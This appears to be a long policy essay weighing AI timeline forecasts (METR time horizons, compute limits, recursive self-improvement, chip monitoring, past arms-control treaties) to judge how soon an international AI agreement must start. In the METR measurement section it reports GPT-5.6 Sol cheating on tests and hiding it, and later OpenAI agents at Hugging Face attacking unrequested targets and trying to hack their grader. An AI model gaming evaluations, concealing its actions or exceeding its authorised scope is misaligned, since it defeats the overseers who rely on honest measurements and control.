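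Larger groups have also erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the AI Digest survey, whose participants expected the top SWE-bench Verified score to be 88% at the end of 2025. The best model reached 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. Over a longer period, forecasters have tended to underestimate progress. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, cites an analysis of benchmark milestones from 2022 to 2025 in which both AI experts and superforecasters, people with proven records on short-range questions, did so. He also cites a panel of 43 superforecasters who gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043. The benchmark errors are a reason to suspect that 12% is too low, though someone can misjudge test scores and still be right about AGI.

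Another check is whether the predicted event gets closer as time passes. In February 2026, by Wesney's account, Metaculus users expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028. In late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed August 2028, so the event was still about two years away. Over the same months, the forecast for the site's more demanding "general AI" moved earlier, from July 2033 to October 2032.

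In an analysis cited by Sarma and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions and found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the forecast, although the data behind that pattern are limited. Recent forecasts break the pattern, since the predicted time until AGI on Metaculus has shrunk from decades to a few years.

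A good record on near-term predictions is also weak evidence for the claims that matter most for a deadline. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades an influential 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His claim that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable lead was wrong, since Chinese models were three to six months behind. His predictions of AGI by 2027 and an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 were still open, and by the time they can be graded, it will be too late to use the results to set a deadline.

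### Where the tests run out

METR needs both successes and failures to fit a model's curve, and the best models no longer fail often enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model solves most of the long tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of results. This is why METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable.

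Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was twice that of the leading model two months earlier. METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter about the estimate, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical artefact.

The trouble got worse in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, it took advantage of flaws in the test software, found solutions that it was not supposed to see and tried to conceal what it had done. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It then had to decide what a cheated task should count as. R&D World gives the results of each choice:

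| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The lowest and highest values are 4.6 doublings apart, which is a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. The lowest could be far too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The cheating is also evidence about the risk of AI escaping human control, regardless of how it affects the horizon.

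Other flaws matter much less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that errors in the human times may inflate the best models' horizons. One correction would lower them by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. A 30% cut is half a doubling, which would delay the date by two months, and a 60% cut would delay it by five months.

Another criticism of the human times, made by Nathan Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, is that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. But such an error mostly shifts every horizon by the same factor, and when ErnestScribbler reworked the data, the doubling time hardly changed.

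Companies could also train their models for the test, deliberately or not. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models stood in 2025, and that the topics were public. A reader replied that the exponential trend goes back six years and also appears in other datasets. This is a better defense of the long-run trend than of the latest score, which forecasters use as their starting point.

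### Assumptions inside the models

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster would have to choose the shape of the curve. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

Going from a 16-hour horizon to a work year takes roughly seven doublings, or 28 months if each doubling takes four months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the total falls to 21 months. If each takes 10% longer, it rises to 38. On the accelerating curve, the total can never exceed 40 months, no matter how many doublings are needed. The curve therefore predicts that AI will reach every horizon, whether a year or a thousand years, before then, so choosing it builds an early arrival into the forecast.

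The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists this difficulty among the "huge weaknesses" of the method based on time horizons, because people disagree strongly about how much the trend accelerates and their answers lead to vastly different dates. That was one reason the group added coding uplift and revenue.

The group has also found mistakes in its own work. One curve on a graph released with *AI 2027* was wrong. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against that curve, and at 1.04 times when measured against a corrected one, so a drawing error could make an accurate forecast look inaccurate. Until August 2026, the group's model also left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI with new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs seem too likely. Lifland now adds time to the model's dates to allow for undiscovered errors. He did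 the same with the 2025 model, moving its median date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 in his own forecast.

Outsiders do little of this checking. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues find that single teams or individuals produce most of the influential models, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results or look for coding errors. Rival groups do this routinely in climate science and macroeconomics. The review should be read with some care, since language models wrote most of the text, although the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Its central criticism is easy to confirm, though, because the forecasters themselves found the errors described above.

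### From test scores to the world

A benchmark score can rise for reasons largely unrelated to general ability. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was supposed to stay difficult for years. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and the best models have since scored too close together for the test to distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues also report an experiment in which GPT-4 had to guess a missing answer option from MMLU questions. It guessed 57% correctly, which suggests that it may have seen the questions during training. They add that developers often report scores obtained with their own prompting methods, and independent testers often get substantially lower ones.

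Most sceptics of short timelines accept that the scores are rising but doubt what follows from them. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), praised METR for building its tasks carefully but called the premise of its graph flawed. He objected to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, and to setting the required success rate at 50%. Some evidence supports his first objection. In a list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) mentions that OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between a job's price and the chance that a model would complete it, a result METR's researcher couldn't explain.

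Setting the required success rate at 50% affects the forecast date more than the trend. If the slope of METR's curve stays the same, requiring a higher success rate divides the horizon by a fixed factor. Naam gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as four hours, a quarter of METR's 16-hour lower bound at 50%. The difference is two doublings, or eight months. If the same curve held at 99%, the horizon would be about ten minutes, and returning to 16 hours would take a little over two years. The 99% figures are only an illustration, because METR's data can't test the curve at that success rate.

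How much an AI's reliability matters depends on the danger. Marcus's objection is strong against forecasts of an automated workforce, because a company can't dismiss its engineers if the AI fails at half its tasks. The objection is weak against a deadline based on cyberattacks, because a hacking agent that succeeds half the time can try again and is already dangerous.

Naam compares the tests with real work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because the people it times are new to each project.

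A constant gap of a factor of 33 would only delay what the forecasts predict, by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's models complete grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will grow every month. However, the evidence covers only five months at one company, and the mix of tasks may have changed during that time.

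METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up research a good deal without finishing long tasks alone. The Indian Express reports that human researchers at Anthropic remain in control and use the models mainly as assistants. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but its estimates of the speed-up range from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

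Anthropic's employees estimate that AI makes them 12 times as productive. Such estimates should be treated with much skepticism, because in an earlier METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The benchmark scores at Anthropic are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's impression. Naam's data are still evidence against forecasts that AI will soon do months of research unaided, but they are weaker evidence against the worry in *Pacing the Frontier*, since AI that only assists researchers can also speed up progress.

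*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even powerful AI would probably not change society quickly. They expect regulation, liability and the slow reorganisation of companies to spread the change over decades, as happened with earlier technologies. Economic data have mostly fit this view so far. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of Denmark that found almost no effect on the labour market through early 2024. People who expect faster change reply that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and that a sufficiently capable AI could itself solve the problems that slow its adoption.

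For setting a deadline, the more important reply to the slow-diffusion argument is that some dangers can arise before AI is widely adopted. An AI company could automate its research while the rest of the economy looked much the same, and outsiders would then have few signs of this. Slow diffusion is a good argument against predicting mass unemployment in 2028, but it does not show that an agreement on automated AI research can wait.

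Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks more training won't bring language models to human level, because they have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. This claim has become harder to defend in its broadest form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, got 62.7% with the standard software it uses to compare models, and got the higher figure only with features that OpenAI had designed. But the best score in March had been about 0.5%, so even the lower result is a large advance on a test meant to resist memorisation.

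LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. In its list of limitations, METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes, and says horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The gap in computer use may be closing, since OpenAI now claims 72.6% for Astra on a test of computer use, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2026 results haven't settled the argument about judgement. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks.

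Even LeCun wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a chance that it would take much longer. If it takes a decade, it will arrive in 2034, and coordinated action that needs a lead time of four years would have to start by 2030.

### Who gains from an early date

Some critics think the dates given by company heads reflect financial interests more than evidence. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) develops this idea most fully in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. "Deep hype" promises a transformation of civilisation at some vague later time, so nobody can check it now and investors stay interested, whereas ordinary hype promises a product soon and collapses if the product disappoints. Venture capitalists profit from the uncertainty because they invest in companies long before those companies make money. The sense that time is running out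 makes people commit in a hurry, and private companies come to look like the natural guardians of humanity's future while regulation looks obsolete.

The companies that spend most on AI also give some of the earliest dates, and people cite the spending as a sign that the dates are sound. This reasoning is circular, and Sarma and colleagues warn against treating the spending and the dates as independent. A company may also spend because it fears that a rival will develop advanced AI first, whatever it believes about timing. The stakes have grown since they wrote, because Anthropic has sold shares to the public.

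Commercial interests also affect the measurements. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR gets most of its funding from private philanthropies and accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the major AI companies. METR's office is one floor below that of the AI Futures Project. People who share a building and colleagues can easily make the same mistake, so agreement between these two groups deserves less weight than agreement between strangers.

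The deep hype argument also has weaknesses. Belsunces Gonçalves works from statements by AGI's promoters and does not test their dates against results, though some of the dates are precise enough to be proved wrong. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, which is now. Amodei wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he expected models at the level of Nobel laureates within one to two years. Because he gave dates, readers can see that his forecast is slipping a little.

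Commercial interests also don't all favor the same claims. A company raising money has reason to promise AGI soon but much less reason to ask for limits on its own research, as Amodei did in September. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips and profits from excitement about AI, opposed that call. Self-interest could also explain the warnings, if talk of danger advertises the product or rules would protect the leading companies from newcomers. But a theory that explains both the promises and the warnings as self-interest would fit almost anything the companies did, so it is little help in judging whether a date is right.

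People without a company to promote also give early dates, and they sometimes move them later. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, when investors would have preferred earlier ones. Checking how far a date moves without the evidence that an interested company controls is more useful than guessing at motives. Without the Anthropic study, the AI Futures Project would return to its August forecasts, which also relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. If a reader distrusts the surveys too, the lowest coding uplift that Kokotajlo considers plausible still puts the automated coder in the spring of 2030.

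## Whether the chance to act ends this decade

If an automated coder arrives by 2030, governments would have only a few years to reach an agreement first. Some campaigners go further and claim that the chance to agree on anything useful will disappear within the decade. They argue that the money, chips and electricity behind AI cannot keep growing as they have. They also argue that AI may soon speed up its own development, that dangerous AI may no longer need data centres large enough for inspectors to find, and that agreement may become politically harder as AI companies grow.

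### Computing power cannot keep growing like this

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes the first argument. It argues that better AI has needed exponential growth in investment and research staff, and that this growth will start to meet bottlenecks around 2030. The world will therefore probably "either reach AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly".

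Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that the computing power, or compute, used to train the largest models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. The world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of only 2.3 a year. When the report came out in September 2025, a leading training run used about 2.5% of that stock. If both trends continue, a single run would need every AI chip in the world some time between mid-2030 and mid-2032. Training compute could then grow no faster than the stock. In practice, the limit would come sooner because companies also need chips to serve their customers.

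Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* identifies power as the constraint most likely to limit scaling, followed by chip manufacturing. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch's estimate that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. But Epoch sees no single compelling reason for the trends to stop before 2030, and it uses that year as the end of its projections, not as a prediction of when scaling will stop.

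The case that spending growth must slow is stronger. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold each year. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year, more than twelve times the $200 billion that Epoch describes as close to 1% of American GDP.

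*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, estimates how much growth in AI training compute would slow once budgets stop growing. The compute of a leading training system was growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies were spending more. The compute a dollar buys grows only about 1.4-fold a year. According to the post, a $140 billion system in 2028 is borderline plausible, but a $770 billion system in 2030 is out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Compute would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but at 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

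None of this shows in the latest figures. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so for a while they can grow by taking a larger share.

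Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects a slowdown for a different reason, which is that adding compute reduces a model's error so little. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a language model's remaining error takes a million times more compute. The error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the error. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks that a computer can mark, gave developers a way to improve their models with less compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he estimated early in 2026 that developers could expand it about tenfold before it used as much compute as the rest of training, and perhaps tenfold again. He predicted "a bit of slowdown this year" and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

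The first part of Ord's prediction looks wrong so far, at least at Anthropic, where METR found benchmark scores rising faster than before. He has a partial answer, since he expected benchmarks to overstate progress on work that can't be graded automatically. His prediction for 2027 is still open.

Ord's critics point to better algorithms. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that even if AI investment stays fixed as a share of GDP, algorithms will improve threefold each year and hardware 1.4-fold. Together, these gains would multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years. This is a good objection if algorithms keep improving at that rate when compute growth slows. They may not, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute.

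Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model on that dependence. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where E is the compute spent on experiments, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find and λ measures how much extra experiments help. After a while A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experiments and training take constant shares of compute, and the horizon keeps responding to compute as it has, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halve one and the other halves too.

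To test part of this, they looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models in which the algorithm stays almost the same while the compute varies. One slope fitted both families well, though they don't consider two families decisive. They then applied their model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. The forecast for AI that completes month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033, and the forecast for an 80% success rate moved back seven years.

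The model leaves out AI that does research, because it treats experiments as the only bottleneck. Its calendar dates are also outdated, because horizons have been doubling in less than the seven months it assumed at the start. But its proportional link between compute growth and horizon growth is still useful. At seven months per doubling, AI reaches a work-year horizon in April 2030. If compute growth halves in January 2029, the last 15 months of progress take 30 months, and the date moves to July 2031. At four months per doubling, AI reaches that horizon in July 2028, before the slowdown begins. Limits on inputs therefore delay the slower forecasts but have little effect on the fast ones.

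A rough example shows how this affects urgency. Assume that, from January 2027, AGI needs up to ten more tenfold increases in effective compute, with every number in that range equally likely. At present rates, effective compute grows about tenfold a year (3.55 times from compute and 3 times from algorithms), so the chance that AGI arrives is about 10% a year. Now suppose that budgets stop growing in 2030 and AGI has not arrived.

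| Starting point | Growth in effective compute | Time until the chance of arrival reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10.7 times a year | 12 months |
| January 2030, algorithms still improve 3 times a year | 4.2 times a year | 13 months |
| January 2030, algorithms improve 1.5 times a year | 2.1 times a year | 26 months |

The ten steps are invented, and a wider range would lengthen every time in the table. If advanced AI hasn't arrived by 2030 and algorithms slow down along with compute, negotiators can take about twice as long for the same risk, but they gain almost no time if algorithms keep their pace. A campaigner who cites the limits to scaling in 2027 should therefore be ready to accept a later deadline in 2031, at least if algorithms have slowed too. The argument is a reason to take the years before 2030 especially seriously, but it doesn't give a date after which an agreement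 would be useless, and slower progress would leave more time to reach one.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts of the fastest progress depend on AI doing more of the research. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

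He combines that with what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could emerge within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027. He thinks it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

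This is the earliest date in the debate and one of the least worked out. Amodei presents it as a worry and gives no calculation. Even if he is right, there would hardly be time to negotiate a treaty. The date is much better suited to measures a company can take by itself, such as admitting outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do.

His claim about the speed of progress has better support from METR's study of Anthropic, though METR dates the change to October 2025 rather than the summer. It remains uncertain whether this acceleration will cause further acceleration.

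Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure that. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even when the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model this happens when

r × e × k > 1.

Here r is the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster, e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and k converts better algorithms into points on that index. They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, and they estimate k at 6.5 from Epoch's data. With those values, e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, to meet the condition. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than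 Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive than the older one did.

Nobody has measured e properly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimate the benefit.

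With e at 9%, the product is about 0.56. Each 1% improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.56%, which leads to 0.31%, and so on until the total is about 2.3%. Feedback of that strength more than doubles the effect of every improvement but eventually fades. Amodei can therefore be right that AI is speeding up its own development even if the acceleration is not self-sustaining. A deadline can be justified without runaway growth if growth is fast enough to bring the arrival date forward.

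The result also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which the paper lists widely varying estimates. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as one estimate has it, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough. If it improves 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%. The return per point is probably rising too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the 2025 Claude models.

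More recently, Anthropic's employees put their gain at twelvefold. If the models behind the rise from fourfold to twelvefold score less than about seven points above Opus 4.8, the recent return is over 15% a point. This calculation relies on self-reports, so it isn't conclusive. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that two of its authors cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

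The acceleration from automating AI research could stall in several ways. In 2024, 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so a shortage of chips may limit automated researchers. AI may also improve only the parts of the process that are easy to check. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its speed, and after that the acceleration ends. Or AI could get much better at mathematics and coding but not at the work that most of the economy needs. That would limit the economic effects more than the danger, because a model that excels at coding is already good at hacking.

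Predictions vary as much as the estimates. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated AI doing all software research and 5% of the research elsewhere. In the simulation, growth became infinite within six years. If AI takes over software research in 2028, this point could come as late as 2034.

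AI self-improvement therefore implies a date only when combined with a forecast of when AI research will be automated. It adds urgency if that forecast is 2027 or 2028, when budgets and chip supplies are still growing quickly. If automated researchers arrive after 2030, compute may be growing much more slowly.

### Whether inspectors can still find the chips

An agreement also needs something the parties can check, and chips are the best candidate at present. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued this in Persuasion in June 2026. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. The data centres use as much power as small cities and appear on satellite images. But algorithms and chips keep improving, and Miotti warns, without saying how he arrived at the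 estimate, that "within a few years" the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives enough detail to check whether the chance to act ends this decade. Its draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

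Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group that stayed under the chip limit couldn't easily break the training limit in secret.

Better algorithms weaken both limits, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that a leading cluster of 2026 could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 4,000 times the threshold of the proposed ban. How soon developers could train an equally capable model within that threshold depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. The table uses estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

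| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What the estimate covers | Years until 4 × 10²⁷ shrinks to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 20 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest models | 9 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 7.5 |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 3.6 |

Counting from 2026, the ban would stop covering today's leading capabilities between 2030 and 2046, depending on the estimate. Only the fastest estimate fits Miotti's figure of a few years. The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A* needs chips to remain a usable means of control for about eleven years. That is possible if the slower estimates are right. If the faster ones are right, the governments would also have to hold back research on algorithms, as they do in the scenario.

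The top row may be the most relevant to a hidden project, which would have few chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who produced the estimates for small and large models, found that algorithmic improvements have mostly helped very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues write an extreme version of this as capability = min(A, T) × T, where better algorithms stop helping once their level, A, exceeds the training compute, T. In that case, a secret laboratory with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop making progress, however clever its researchers were.

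However, researchers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because their employers kept buying more chips. A ban would give them a reason to look for methods that work with few chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well as training, but inspectors would find it much harder to monitor research than to count chips.

Delay makes a treaty harder to enforce even if the chance to act doesn't end suddenly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a treaty that starts in 2030 instead of 2027 needs a training compute limit 27 times lower to give the same protection. Sixteen hidden H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks, so the chip limit would also have to fall, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. The number of chips also grows. With the world's stock of AI chips growing 2.3 times a year,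 someone who had hidden 1% of it in September 2028 would have nearly five times the compute of the largest training run of September 2025.

The first company to build a dangerous new model, on the other hand, will probably need one of the largest data centres in the world, and those are getting easier to see. A 9-gigawatt site would be hard to hide from a satellite. Counting chips should therefore still work in 2030 for an agreement meant to stop the first such model, provided that compute remains as important as it is now. The gradual loss of effectiveness is a bigger problem for an agreement that has to hold for decades afterwards.

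### Politics without a timetable

Even if inspectors could enforce a treaty, governments would still have to want one. The gap between the United States and China could make them more or less willing to agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With so small a lead, neither country can be confident of winning a race, so both have a reason to negotiate. Automated research might change that. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI progress accelerates, a slight difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power. A government that believed it was about to gain such an advantage would have less reason to give it up. Its rival might become desperate for a deal but would have less to offer in return.

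The growing power of AI companies is a more common worry. Anthropic spends about 90 times as much on compute as it did in 2023, and an industry of that size has money for lobbying and many investors who would lose money from a pause. But so far, some of the largest companies have asked for preparations for a slowdown. Opposition to the industry has also grown. Cunningham and colleagues report that The Economist counted at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

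Frightening events have moved governments quickly, but mostly towards national measures. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. By June, according to Miotti, the Trump administration had set up voluntary reviews of new models and used export controls to bar foreigners from a scaled-back version of Mythos. The reviews could help an international agreement later, because officials learn how to test models. But by using export controls, the government treats AI as an advantage to keep from other countries, which makes it harder to win support for an agreement. Miotti sees "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation", although he counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who want binding limits on superintelligence.

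The Hugging Face attack helped persuade Amodei that the whole industry should slow down, though he noted that it was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt. A worse incident could persuade more people, but it could also come too late, or lead governments to blame each other and speed up their own programmes. Nobody can predict the year in which any of this might happen, and a country that waits for an accident to create the political will to act is relying on that accident being survivable but still serious enough to change minds.

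## How long an agreement takes to reach

The examples so far have assumed that the lead time for an agreement, L, is four years. Past treaties give a rough idea of how long the diplomacy takes, and researchers have published some estimates for the engineering.

### Five treaties that succeeded

The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

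| Treaty | First serious proposal | Formal talks open | Signed | In force | Years, proposal to signature | Years, proposal to force | Years, talks to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | April 1954 | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| Non-Proliferation | October 1958 | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 9.7 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| INF | November 1981 | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
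| Chemical Weapons | March 1972 | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 17.1 |
| Montreal | April 1983 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Choosing the first serious proposal takes some judgement. In the table, the test ban starts with Jawaharlal Nehru's appeal for a halt to testing, the Non-Proliferation Treaty with an Irish draft resolution at the UN, and the Montreal Protocol with a Nordic proposal to restrict CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals. The INF Treaty starts with Ronald Reagan's offer to cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Counting from NATO's offer of talks in December 1979 would add two years.

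The median time to entry into force is 9.5 years from proposal and 4.9 years from the opening of formal talks. Four years is therefore slightly optimistic even if governments begin formal talks at once.

The Montreal Protocol was agreed fastest because much of the work was already done. Governments had signed a framework convention in Vienna in 1985, a small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. The negotiators asked for only a 50% cut at first, and they included a procedure for tightening the cuts later without ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure because, with algorithms improving threefold a year, a limit on training compute would become 243 times too loose during five years of talks.

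The test ban talks lasted almost five years, largely because the two sides disagreed over how many inspections a year would be enough to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. In July 1963 the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty and finished in ten days, since each side could detect the remaining kinds of test from outside the other's territory. The INF talks stopped when the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983 and resumed in 1985. In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal also limit American missile defences, and he and Reagan signed within ten months. In both cases most of the lead time was spent waiting for someone to give up a demand, which makes L very hard to forecast.

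The number of countries that must ratify an agreement also affects how long it takes. The test ban needed only three and took effect two months after they signed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 and took more than four years.

These cases also help assess Dawn Song's claim that people cannot reliably build what they need for coordination during a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came ten months before the test ban, and fear of nuclear war probably made both leaders more willing to settle. But their scientists had been working on how to detect tests since 1958, so the crisis sped up the last stage of a long effort. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also built on earlier work, because the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under the treaty, had existed since 1957. A frightening AI accident could shorten talks in the same way, but it would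 not create an agency to carry out inspections.

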